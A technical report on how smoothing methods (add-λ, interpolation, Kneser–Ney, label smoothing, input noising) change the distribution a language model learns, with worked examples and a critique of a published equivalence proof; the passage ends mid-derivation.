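# Smoothing and regularised maximum-likelihood training of language models: what they change in the learned distribution

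## Maximum likelihood and the problem of unseen text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers usually train one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the training text the highest probability. A model that fully met this goal would give no probability to anything the training text doesn't contain. Smoothing moves some probability from the continuations that occurred in the data to those that did not, either by altering the data's frequencies before training or by adding a penalty to the loss. The training target then differs from the distribution in the data, which changes the model's predictions and the text it generates. Models that work by counting word sequences need smoothing to function, but it is optional for neural models.

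### Entropy, divergence and perplexity

Language models represent text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of size K. A token's context, written x, is all the text before it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given its context, including a final marker that ends the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that without this marker, the probabilities of texts would sum to one separately for each length.

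Three distributions matter throughout this report. The true distribution p is the unknown source of the text. The empirical distribution p̂ gives the frequencies in the training data, with zero for anything that did not occur. The model's distribution is q. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) complains that machine-learning accounts routinely write P for all three.

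Suppose that after some context p gives probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, while q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of p, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is 0.69 (natural logarithms here and below). It is the average loss of a predictor that knows p exactly. The cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, is the average loss of the model on text from p, and here it comes to 1.20. The difference, 0.51, is the forward KL divergence:

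KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

KL(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. Swapping p and q gives the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which is 0.37 in this example.

The two directions differ most when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other does not. If q puts all its probability on the first token, KL(p‖q) is infinite, because the second token occurs half the time and q gives it zero probability, while KL(q‖p) is only 0.69. Forward KL penalises a model for missing what the data contain, whereas reverse KL penalises it for producing what they do not.

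Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.4 for the model with 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for the model that rules out the second token. In practice, this makes it useful for comparing models that give some tokens zero probability. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that if one server limits a model to its 20 most likely tokens and another limits it to its 30 most likely, the KL divergence is infinite, while the total variation distance stays informative.

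Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on text held out of training. In the two-token example, a predictor that knows p has perplexity 2, and the model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has perplexity 3.3, worse than an even guess. Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

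### What maximum likelihood minimises

Take a corpus of N texts. The model's average loss per text on that corpus is the cross-entropy between p̂ and q, and it splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖q)

The entropy H(p̂) does not depend on the model, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising KL(p̂‖q). This divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the model reproduces the corpus frequencies exactly. Such a match would be harmless with unlimited data, because p̂ would converge to p, but it is a problem with any finite corpus, where p̂ and p differ.

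A sum over whole texts is an awkward object, because there are infinitely many of them. The chain rule for KL turns it into a sum over single predictions:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

Here p(x) is the probability that a text from p begins with x. The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between p and q is a sum of next-token log ratios. Averaging that sum over texts from p and grouping the terms by context gives the formula. For example, suppose half the texts from p begin with a and half with b, and q matches p everywhere except after a, where it has the 0.9-and-0.1 error above. The divergence between the two distributions over whole texts is then 1/2 × 0.51, or about 0.26. If only one text in a hundred began with a, the same error would give a divergence of about 0.005.

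*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) proves the rule for language models with finite cross-entropy. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives a version that also holds when the divergence is infinite, and adds the convention that predictions in contexts of probability zero can be anything.

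Under that convention, replacing p with p̂ gives each context x the weight c(x)/N, where c(x) is the number of times x occurs. Maximum likelihood therefore fits common contexts closely and rare ones only as far as the model has capacity left. A context that never occurs has weight zero, so the training loss is the same whatever the model predicts there.

The chain rule is also why KL is the usual measure of distance between language models. Total variation has no such decomposition, as Price and colleagues stress, so the distances at each token do not simply add up to the distance between texts. Even KL must be estimated when both models are neural, since nobody can enumerate all texts. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) draw texts from p, compute the next-token divergence exactly at each step and add up the results. They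 prove that this estimate is at least as precise as the usual one, which averages the log ratios of whole texts.

### Zero counts and infinite loss

Suppose a context x occurs three times in the corpus, twice before the token a and once before b, and the vocabulary has five tokens, a to e. This context contributes 2 ln q(a|x) + ln q(b|x) to the log-likelihood. Any probability given to c, d or e must come from a or b, which lowers the sum. The maximum is at the observed frequencies, (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). This prediction is perfect by the training criterion, because its KL divergence from p̂ is zero and its loss of 0.64 equals the entropy of the three observations.

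If c never follows x in the training text but does in a new text, the model gives that pair probability zero. The probability of the whole text is a product that includes this zero, so it is also zero and the loss is infinite, however well the model predicts every other token. One such pair in a test set of a million tokens makes the perplexity infinite. Zero probabilities can also cause errors in applications. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, describe a speech recogniser that cannot output a correct transcription containing an unseen word sequence, no matter how clear the recording is.

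Most possible word pairs never occur in a training corpus. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate which of eight words follow which in 9,332 restaurant queries. They chose words that go together, such as "want", "eat", "Chinese" and "lunch", yet 32 of the 64 pairs never occur. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens and have a vocabulary of 29,066 words, which allows about 844 million pairs, so at most about one possible pair in a thousand appears. The data is even sparser for longer contexts. Only six different words follow "It cannot be" in the Shakespeare corpus, and a model that counts four-word sequences ends up reproducing a line of *King John*.

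More data does not eliminate the problem of unseen text. The counting model in *Shades of Zero* (2025) uses a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens and shortens the context until it finds a match, but it still has to add 0.1 to its counts to avoid zeros. Splitting words into fragments ensures that every word can be written in known tokens, but a sequence of those tokens can still be new.

### The classical cures

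Counting models of this kind are n-gram models: they keep only the last n−1 tokens of the context, and c(x) then counts every occurrence of those tokens in the corpus. The simplest repair is add-λ smoothing, which adds a constant λ to every count, seen or unseen, before dividing:

q(y|x) = (c(x,y) + λ) / (c(x) + Kλ)

With λ = 1 the example becomes (3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8). The loss on the three training observations rises from 0.64 to 1.12, and in exchange the unseen c costs 2.08 instead of infinity. *Language Modeling* (2016), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, rewrites the formula as a mixture of the observed frequencies with the uniform distribution u:

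q(·|x) = (1−ε) p̂(·|x) + ε u, with ε = Kλ / (c(x) + Kλ)

The mixing weight ε falls as the context becomes more common. In the example, ε is 5/8. If the context had occurred 3,000 times, ε would be less than 0.002.

Adding one makes ε far too big because vocabularies are large and most contexts are rare. In the restaurant data, "want" occurs 927 times against a vocabulary of 1,446, so ε is about 0.61 and the probability of "to" after "want" drops from 0.66 to 0.26. The probability of "food" after "Chinese" falls tenfold. A smaller λ reduces this effect, but Jurafsky and Martin report that the method still works poorly for language modelling. It also treats all unseen tokens alike. Chen and Goodman gave the standard example in a 1996 conference paper of the same title. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the data, add-one smoothing makes them equally likely, although "the"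 is a far more common word than "thou".

Interpolation deals with this by mixing in something better informed than u. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed in 1980 to take a weighted average of the frequencies after the full context and the frequencies after a shorter one, which has more data behind it. The shorter context's distribution is itself an average with a still shorter one, down to plain word frequencies and sometimes the uniform distribution. Say that the five tokens have overall frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0) in the corpus, and let ε be 0.25:

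| Estimate after x | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies, p̂ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Interpolation, ε = 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0 |

Interpolation gives c a higher probability than d because c is more common, and it changes the probabilities of the two observed tokens less than add-one does. The token e never appears in the corpus, so its probability stays at zero, which is why the chain ends with u.

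Practitioners set the weights on held-out text, usually with less smoothing for contexts that have higher counts. They cannot use the training data because p̂ already has the highest likelihood there, so the best choice would always be ε = 0.

Good–Turing estimation uses the sequences that occur exactly once to estimate how often new ones will appear. It gives all unseen sequences together the share of the corpus that these once-only sequences make up, and lowers the counts of rare sequences to compensate. Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed amount from every non-zero count and redistributes it according to how many different contexts a word follows, rather than how often the word occurs. "Francisco" may be a frequent word, but it follows almost nothing except "San", so it should get little probability after any other word.

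Chen and Goodman compared the main methods on news, broadcast transcripts, telephone conversations and the mixed Brown corpus, over a wide range of training sizes. Additive smoothing did badly. Their own variant of Kneser–Ney, which uses separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more, outperformed every other method they tried and became the standard baseline. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) still uses parts of this method, building its n-gram models by subtracting a fixed discount and interpolating with shorter contexts.

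### Why a neural model differs

A neural language model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. An exponential is always positive, so no token ever gets exactly zero. A token that scores 20 below the favourite has a probability of about two in a billion at most, and its loss is 20 or a little more. That is large but finite, and the model can evaluate any text without smoothing. (Keeping only the likeliest tokens when generating text puts the zeros back.)

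Softmax alone would do little to solve this problem. If the network had a separate, unconstrained score for every token in every context, maximum likelihood would push the scores of c, d and e in the example above down without limit, and the model's distribution would approach (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) without reaching it.

Neural language models can generalise to unseen text because all contexts share the same parameters. The model in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives each word a learned vector and computes next-word probabilities from the vectors of the preceding words. Words with similar roles end up with similar vectors, and a small change in the vectors makes only a small change in the probabilities. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", which shares almost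 no word sequences with it. A table of counts carries evidence over only where the words are identical, so it cannot do this. The table would also be too large to fill. For ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, while the size of the neural network grows only in proportion to the vocabulary and the context length.

The training loss places no constraint on contexts of weight zero, so the model's predictions there come from the parameters that fit similar contexts. Aboulalaâ gives this as the reason for fitting a parametric model when p̂ is already known, since even a smoothed p̂ covers only a vanishing fraction of possible texts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that a simplified two-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can implement a form of add-λ smoothing by using the beginning-of-text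 marker as a source of extra counts. It also shows that the model's soft matching of contexts resembles Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation.

Smoothing is still useful for neural models. Bengio and colleagues got better predictions by averaging their network with an interpolated trigram model, and they trained the network with a penalty on large weights. The target of plain maximum likelihood is still p̂, so a network with enough capacity to fit individual contexts will keep widening the score gaps between seen and unseen tokens for as long as training continues, because each widening lowers the loss a little. Smoothing makes the optimal gap finite. With the add-one target of (3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8), the loss is lowest when the score for a is ln 3 (about 1.1) above that of each unseen token. Label smoothing, the most familiar neural version, smooths the target of every training prediction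 by the same ε, regardless of how often the context occurs.

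## How smoothing the data equals adding a penalty to the loss

Dataset smoothing mixes p̂ with a smoothing distribution s and runs ordinary maximum likelihood on the mixture. Regularised maximum likelihood keeps p̂ and adds a penalty that grows as the model q moves away from s. When the penalty is the forward divergence KL(s‖q), both procedures minimise the same function, up to a constant and a scale factor, so they have the same best model.

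### The identity

Cross-entropy, −Σ p̃ ln q, takes the logarithm of the model only. The target's probabilities are plain multipliers, so the cross-entropy of a mixture is the mixture of the cross-entropies. With p̃ = (1−ε)p̂ + εs:

H(p̃, q) = (1−ε) H(p̂, q) + ε H(s, q)

The last term splits into H(s) + KL(s‖q), and H(s) does not depend on the model. Dividing by 1−ε then gives:

H(p̃, q) / (1−ε) = H(p̂, q) + w · KL(s‖q) + constant, with w = ε/(1−ε)

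The left side is the loss on smoothed data, and the right side is the maximum-likelihood loss plus a penalty of weight w. Since ε = w/(1+w), an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a w of about 0.111. A penalty with the same weight as the maximum-likelihood loss (w = 1) is equivalent to replacing half of the data with s.

The derivation assumes nothing about q, so the two losses have proportional gradients at every step of training, whether q is a table of counts or a transformer. It does assume that s stays fixed and that the penalty is the forward divergence. The reverse divergence KL(q‖s) contains the term Σ q ln q, which weights each log-probability by the model's own probability, and no fixed dataset can reproduce those weights. The identity fails for entropy penalties for the same reason. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Better Understanding of Label Smoothing in Neural Machine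 Translation* that the effective target of these penalties, the data minus a multiple of the model's own prediction, is not a probability distribution.

The loss on smoothed data equals H(p̃) + KL(p̃‖q), so the best unrestricted model is the mixture p̃ = (1−ε)p̂ + εs. If the model cannot represent this mixture exactly, successful training finds the distribution in its family with the smallest KL(p̃‖q).

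Take the context that occurred twice before a and once before b, in a vocabulary of five tokens, and mix in the uniform distribution with ε = 0.1. Here are the two losses and their weighted sum for four possible predictions:

| Prediction (a, b, then each of c, d, e) | Loss on data, H(p̂, q) | Loss on uniform, H(u, q) | 0.9 and 0.1 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.637 | infinite | infinite |
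| 0.665, 0.332, 0.001 | 0.640 | 4.447 | 1.020 |
| 0.62, 0.32, 0.02 | 0.699 | 2.671 | 0.896 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

The third row is the mixture, which has the lowest combined loss any prediction can reach. Its loss on the data is 0.06 higher than in the second row, but its loss on the uniform part is far lower.

Gao and colleagues tried ε = 1 on two translation tasks. The mixture is then u, so the data no longer matter. A uniform prediction has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. Their models had a perplexity of about 10,000 on development text, which is the right order of magnitude for the vocabularies they used.

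### Label smoothing

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), for a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. They thought that the ordinary target, with probability 1 on the observed label, made the network overfit and adapt poorly, so they trained on (1−ε) times that target plus ε times a fixed distribution. Any fixed distribution can be used, and they suggested the label frequencies, but in their experiments they gave every label probability 1/1,000 and set ε = 0.1. The error rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

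*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) keeps the general definition and treats the uniform distribution as the usual case. Here, label smoothing means only the uniform case, s = u, applied to every prediction. For a language model, the target at each position assigns probability 1 − ε + ε/K to the token that occurred and ε/K to every other token.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is q(y) − p̃(y), the model's probability minus the target's. With the ordinary target, this is positive for every token that did not occur, so each training step lowers that token's score. With label smoothing, the derivative for such a token is q(y) − ε/K, which becomes negative when the token's probability falls below ε/K, so training then raises its score. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with ε = 0.1, that threshold is two in a million.

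The gap between the observed token and the rest then settles at ln(1 + K(1−ε)/ε) for a context that occurs once, which is about 13.0 for the 50,000-token vocabulary and 9.1 for Szegedy's 1,000 image labels. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) relates the penalty to the average distance of the scores below the highest score, which lies between KL(u‖q) and KL(u‖q) + ln K. Lowering the penalty therefore pushes the scores together. (The paper's printed bounds hold if the divergence is replaced with the cross-entropy H(u, q), which is larger by ln K.)

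The smoothed loss cannot reach zero. At a context that occurs once, with K = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, a model that matches the smoothed target exactly still has a smoothed loss of 1.41, of which 0.09 comes from the data term. Perplexity computed from this loss would be 4.1, but the model's actual perplexity on the token is 1.1, so perplexity must be computed from the plain loss, H(p̂, q).

Szegedy and colleagues also describe label smoothing as random relabelling, which, with probability ε, replaces the true label with a draw from u. Because the loss is linear in the target distribution, its average over the draws equals the smoothed loss, so training can have the same average effect without sampling labels. In a language model, this relabelling changes only the target, and the true token stays in the context for the next prediction.

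Linearity also means that smoothing a random half of the positions with ε = 0.1 gives the same average loss as smoothing all of them with ε = 0.05. So when Gao and colleagues found that translations generally improved as they smoothed a larger share of tokens, they were in effect finding that a larger ε helped, up to 0.1.

For a context that occurs several times, the loss averages the targets. In the a, a, b example the targets are (0.92, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) twice and (0.02, 0.92, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) once, and their average is (0.62, 0.32, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). Gao and colleagues derive the optimum for one position and add in a footnote that repeated contexts move it towards the corpus frequencies. In their example, one translator renders the German "Danke" as "Thank you." and another as "Thank you very much." After "Thank you", the best prediction splits 1−ε equally between the full stop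 and "very", and spreads ε over the vocabulary.

An implementation copied from recent papers may weight the penalty incorrectly. Huang and colleagues multiply a sum over the training examples by ε/K, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) repeats the formula. The factor should be ε divided by the number of examples, because the penalty is an average over them like the rest of the loss.

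### Fixed weights and count-dependent weights

Label smoothing and add-λ smoothing, which writers often equate, both mix the observed frequencies with u but differ in how much weight they give u.

Suppose the loss counts the data at context x c(x) times, as maximum likelihood does, and adds KL(s‖q(·|x)) with some weight r(x). The identity applies to each context separately, so the best prediction is:

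q(·|x) = (c(x) p̂(·|x) + r(x) s) / (c(x) + r(x))

The share of s is r/(c(x)+r), where r can depend on the count c(x). Label smoothing applies the penalty at every token, so a context x that occurs c(x) times receives it c(x) times. Then r = w·c(x), the count cancels, and the share is w/(1+w) = ε for every context. In add-λ smoothing, r is the constant Kλ, so the share is the add-λ weight Kλ/(c(x)+Kλ), which shrinks as c(x) grows.

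The five-token example shows how far apart they end up. Take ε = 0.1 for label smoothing and λ = 0.1 for add-λ, and let the context occur either 3 times or 3,000 times with the same two-to-one split:

| Method | Share of u | a | b | Each of c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, 3 occurrences | 10% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing, 3,000 occurrences | 10% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
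| Add-λ, 3 occurrences | 14.3% | 0.600 | 0.314 | 0.029 |
| Add-λ, 3,000 occurrences | 0.017% | 0.6666 | 0.3333 | 0.00003 |

When the context occurs 3 times, label smoothing and add-λ nearly agree. At 3,000 occurrences, label smoothing gives the token c a probability of 0.02, equivalent to about 60 appearances, although c never appeared in that context. Add-λ could reproduce label smoothing only if λ grew in proportion to the count, from 0.067 at 3 occurrences to 66.7 at 3,000.

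With unlimited data, add-λ estimates converge to the true distribution p, because the weight on u goes to zero in every context that keeps recurring. Label-smoothed estimates converge to (1−ε)p + εu instead, because ε stays fixed however much training text there is.

Huang and colleagues show that label smoothing is equivalent to maximum a posteriori estimation, which picks the most probable prediction given the data and a prior belief about what predictions look like. A suitable prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose logarithm is λ Σ ln q(y) plus a constant. Adding this logarithm once to the log-likelihood of all c observations of a context gives add-λ smoothing. To get label smoothing, the proof gives each training example its own prediction vector and its own copy of the prior, so a context that occurs 3,000 times has 3,000 copies. Unlike an ordinary prior, this one grows with the data,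 so its influence never fades.

Researchers in information retrieval have long distinguished the two kinds of weight. In *A Study of Smoothing Methods for Language Models*, Zhai and Lafferty examine an approach in which a search engine estimates a small language model for each document and ranks documents by the probability their models give to the query. Puurula (2013) observes in *Cumulative Progress in Language Models for Information Retrieval* that the field's standard smoothing methods all interpolate with a background model and differ in how they set the weight. Dirichlet prior smoothing has the same form as add-λ, with the document's length in place of c(x) and background word frequencies in place of u. Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation with a constant weight corresponds to label smoothing.

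### What the proof of equivalence shows

Malagutti and colleagues state a theorem that label smoothing of an n-gram model is the same as add-λ smoothing. Under this theorem, maximum likelihood with a uniform penalty of strength w gives exactly the add-λ estimates, with λ = w/K. They believe this is the first formal link between the two methods.

Their paper contains two different objectives, though. The one in the main text puts the penalty inside the sum over contexts, so that c(x) multiplies both the data term and the penalty:

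Σₓ c(x) · [KL(p̂(·|x)‖q(·|x)) + w · KL(u‖q(·|x))]

This has r(x) = w·c(x), and its minimum is (p̂ + wu)/(1+w), interpolation with a fixed weight. The proof in the appendix starts from another expression:

Σₓ c(x) · KL(p̂(·|x)‖q(·|x)) + w · Σₓ KL(u‖q(·|x))

Here the penalty appears once per context, r(x) is the constant w, and the minimum is add-λ smoothing with λ = w/K. The algebra from there on is correct. So the paper proves that add-λ smoothing equals maximum likelihood with a uniform penalty applied once per context. It doesn't prove that add-λ smoothing equals label smoothing as used in neural training, which applies the penalty at every token. The displayed objective describes this form of label smoothing, whose classical counterpart is interpolation with u.

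The second sum in the appendix version runs over every possible context, including those that never occur in the corpus. In an unseen context only the penalty applies, so the best prediction is u, which is what the add-λ formula gives when c(x) is zero. Ordinary training cannot reproduce this because it covers only the contexts in its data. To match add-λ on those contexts, it would have to divide the penalty at each token by c(x), which is easy when a context is one or two words and a table of counts is available.

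The choice of weighting still matters for a modern neural model, whose context is the entire preceding text. Apart from the openings of texts, nearly every such context occurs exactly once, and at c = 1 both weightings give u a share of w/(1+w). An unrestricted model would therefore learn the same distribution in those contexts under either weighting. But a neural network pools evidence across similar contexts, and this pooled evidence acts as the count. Every token in the pool has the same ε in its target, so the network learns a share of ε for u however many similar contexts it has seen. A once-per-context penalty would do the same if it counted only exact repeats. A neural version of add-λ would need some measure of how much relevant evidence the model has, which label smoothing lacks.

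### Mixing predictions and mixing whole texts

The identity applies just as well when p̂ and s are distributions over whole texts. Mixing at that level means training on a corpus in which a fraction ε of the texts come from s, and the penalty is KL(s‖q) over texts. By the chain rule for KL, this penalty weights each context by how often s produces it. If N is the number of training texts, r(x) = N·w·s(x), and the share of s in the prediction after x is:

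ε s(x) / ((1−ε) p̂(x) + ε s(x))

where p̂(x) and s(x) are the probabilities that a text from each source begins with x. Suppose x is the opening twenty tokens of one training text among 20,000, and s is a simple n-gram generator that produces this opening with probability 10⁻³⁰. With ε = 0.1, the share of s is around 10⁻²⁷. The prediction after x is effectively unsmoothed. After an opening that only s produces, on the other hand, the share is 1.

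Mixing whole texts therefore adds new material to the corpus and barely changes the predictions inside the original texts. Label smoothing softens every prediction inside the training texts and doesn't directly constrain anything outside them. Both operations fit the formula (1−ε)p̂ + εs, but mixing applies it to the distribution over whole texts, while label smoothing applies it to each next-token distribution.

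### Turning any smoother into a penalty

Malagutti and colleagues claim more generally that every n-gram smoothing method corresponds to some term added to the maximum-likelihood loss. The identity above doesn't obviously cover Good–Turing and Kneser–Ney smoothing, because they do not simply mix in a fixed distribution. The paper handles them by recording where each smoother moves probability.

Let p̃ be the output of any smoother. Some outcomes gain probability, and p₊ is the distribution proportional to those gains. Others lose it, and p₋ is proportional to the losses. With Z₊ and Z₋ as the total gain and the total loss:

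p̃ = p̂ + Z₊p₊ − Z₋p₋

Both p̂ and p̃ sum to one, so the total probability gained equals the total lost. Both totals also equal the total variation distance between p̂ and p̃, because the event on which the two distributions differ most is the set of all outcomes that gained probability. Z therefore denotes all three quantities.

In the earlier table, interpolation changed the estimate from (0.667, 0.333, 0, 0, 0) to (0.575, 0.300, 0.100, 0.025, 0). It lowered a by 0.092 and b by 0.033, and raised c by 0.100 and d by 0.025, so Z is 0.125. The gains p₊ are (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0) and the losses p₋ are (0.733, 0.267, 0, 0, 0).

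Putting the decomposition into the cross-entropy and using linearity gives:

KL(p̃‖q) = KL(p̂‖q) + Z · KL(p₊‖q) − Z · KL(p₋‖q) + constant

The last divergence has a minus sign because the smoother subtracted that probability. Malagutti and colleagues print a plus in the revised preprint they posted on 30 April 2024. Their decomposition of p̃ has the minus, both in the main text and at the start of the proof, but the regulariser they define from it adds the two divergences. They also change the minus to a plus in the proof when they substitute the decomposition into the cross-entropy. As of February 2026, the ACL Anthology listed no correction to the version published in June 2024.

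The plus cannot be right, because p̂ + Zp₊ + Zp₋ sums to 1 + 2Z and a distribution must sum to 1. With a minus, the target p̂ + Zp₊ − Zp₋ does sum to 1. The constant cannot absorb the error, because the two versions differ by 2Z·KL(p₋‖q), which changes with the model.

The theorem holds once the sign is corrected, but it differs slightly from the paper's verbal description of it. The added term penalises neglect of p₊ and rewards neglect of p₋, so it can be negative and is not a regulariser in the usual sense. Such a term trivially exists, since KL(p̃‖q) − KL(p̂‖q) always qualifies. The useful part of the theorem is its description of which probabilities the smoother raises and which it lowers.

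The exact equivalence is also undesirable for a neural model. KL(p̃‖q) is minimised at q = p̃, and here p̃ is a smoothed n-gram model. A network that fully minimised this objective would reproduce that model and learn nothing from longer contexts, so the added term has to be weaker than the theorem requires.

With strength γ and the correct sign, the target becomes p̂ + γ(p̃ − p̂) = (1−γ)p̂ + γp̃. This is the ordinary mixture with s = p̃ and ε = γ, so p₊ and p₋ drop out of the calculation. Any smoother therefore becomes a proper, non-negative penalty KL(p̃‖q) with weight γ/(1−γ), and the only parameter to tune is γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

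### What two positive weights fit

The paper instead gives the two divergences separate strengths, γ₊ and γ₋, and tunes both over five positive values from 0.005 to 0.5. With the plus sign as printed, linearity again gives the best unrestricted model:

q = (p̂ + γ₊Zp₊ + γ₋Zp₋) / (1 + (γ₊ + γ₋)Z)

This is a mixture of three distributions. One of them, p₋, covers only outcomes that occurred in the data and concentrates on those whose probabilities the smoother was meant to lower. Raising γ₋ therefore moves the model back towards the observed data, counteracting the smoothing.

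The five-token example shows the size of the effect. The paper's search selected the weights 0.1 and 0.5 for Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. This method had the best perplexity and translation scores of those compared.

| Objective | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies, p̂ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpolated target, p̃ | 0.575 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Both weights 1, minus sign | 0.575 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0 |
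| Both weights 1, plus sign | 0.607 | 0.293 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 |
| γ₊ = 0.1, γ₋ = 0.5, minus sign | 0.654 | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0 |
| γ₊ = 0.1, γ₋ = 0.5, plus sign | 0.663 | 0.326 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0 |

When both weights are 1, the version with the plus sign does not produce the smoothed target given by the theorem. With the tuned weights, the sign makes little difference in this example, because both versions stay close to the data and give the unseen tokens a little over 1% of the probability in total, compared with 12.5% in p̃.

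The sign matters more at the level of whole texts, which is where the paper states its theorem. The WikiText-2 training set has 23,767 texts of about 100 tokens each, so p̂ gives a typical text a probability of about one in 24,000. A model that predicts each word from the previous one gives any particular 100-token text a probability close to zero (10⁻¹⁰⁰ if each token has a one-in-ten chance). The two distributions therefore barely overlap, Z is close to 1, p₊ is almost the same as p̃, and p₋ is almost the same as p̂. With weights 0.1 and 0.5, the printed objective fits (1.5p̂ + 0.1p̃)/1.6, which is about 6% p̃. With the minus sign, it would fit (0.5p̂ + 0.1p̃)/0.6, which is about 17% p̃.

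If the experiments minimised the objective as printed, the gains that Malagutti and colleagues report come from a light interpolation between the data and an n-gram model. The wrong sign does not invalidate these gains, since they were measured and do not depend on the theorem, but it does affect what they are evidence for. A model trained with those weights did not learn the Jelinek–Mercer distribution, and the tuned γ₋ mostly controls how much more weight the data get than the smoother. Training on (1−ε)p̂ + εp̃ directly would test the same idea with a single weight whose meaning is clear.

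## Choosing what to mix in: word frequencies, n-grams, noise and other models

With ε fixed, the smoothing distribution s determines which tokens receive the probability that smoothing takes from the data. Suppose "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in the training text, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and ε is 0.1. The table shows how much probability four choices of s add to individual tokens, in millionths. The uniform column is calculated from the vocabulary size, and the others use invented but realistic frequencies.

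| Token | Uniform | Word frequencies | Frequencies after "is" | Teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 10 | 2 | 80,000 |
| Lyon | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| a | 2 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| the | 2 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| banana | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |
| All others together | 99,990 | 92,989 | 81,998 | 11,800 |

The uniform distribution needs no computation, but it adds as much probability to "banana" as to "Lyon". Word frequencies need one counting pass over the corpus and K stored numbers. They favour "the" and "a", which could well come next ("the largest city in the country"), but they would favour them just as much after "San". Training raises a token's score when the model gives it less probability than the amount in the table.

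The teacher model conditions on the whole context and assigns most of the added probability to "Paris". This makes the target for "Paris" 0.98, compared with 0.90 in the other three columns. The same ε therefore softens the target much less when s gives the correct token high probability, so smoothing distributions compared at equal ε can also differ in how much they soften the target.

### Smoothed n-gram models

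Counting which tokens followed the last one or two tokens gives an s that depends on the context. Malagutti and colleagues build it from any of the classical smoothers, which differ in which sequences they make less probable. Good–Turing smoothing replaces a sequence's count r with (r+1)·N(r+1)/N(r), where N(r) is the number of different sequences that occur r times. If 1,000 sequences occur once and 400 occur twice, each sequence that occurs once gets an adjusted count of 0.8. The formula breaks down at high counts, because the adjusted count is zero whenever no sequence occurs exactly r+1 times. In 1995, William Gale and Geoffrey Sampson proposed filling these gaps by linear regression.

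Katz smoothing (1987) does not change counts above a threshold, usually a high single digit. It lowers smaller counts by factors derived from Good–Turing and gives the freed probability to unseen tokens, in proportion to their frequency after a shorter context. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation with a fixed weight instead takes the same fraction of each observed token's probability.

These methods need one counting pass before training. At each position, the training program looks up the last n−1 tokens to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The counts come from the same corpus as p̂, so they add no new evidence, only the assumption that distant tokens matter less than near ones.

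### Noise in the context

Input noising produces a similar mixture without computing s. It replaces random context tokens during training and, in its simplest form, leaves the target token unchanged. Several groups had already blanked out random input words to reduce overfitting before *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) connected the practice to n-gram smoothing.

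Take a bigram model, which predicts a token y from the previous token w alone, and a corpus of T tokens. Let f(y) = c(y)/T be the frequency of y. With probability ε, noising replaces the previous token with a random draw from f. The pair (w, y) can then arise in two ways. An original pair survives with probability 1−ε. Alternatively, at any of the c(y) positions where y comes next, noising replaces the previous token (probability ε) and happens to draw w (probability f(w)). The expected count is:

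E[c(w,y)] = (1−ε) c(w,y) + ε f(w) c(y)

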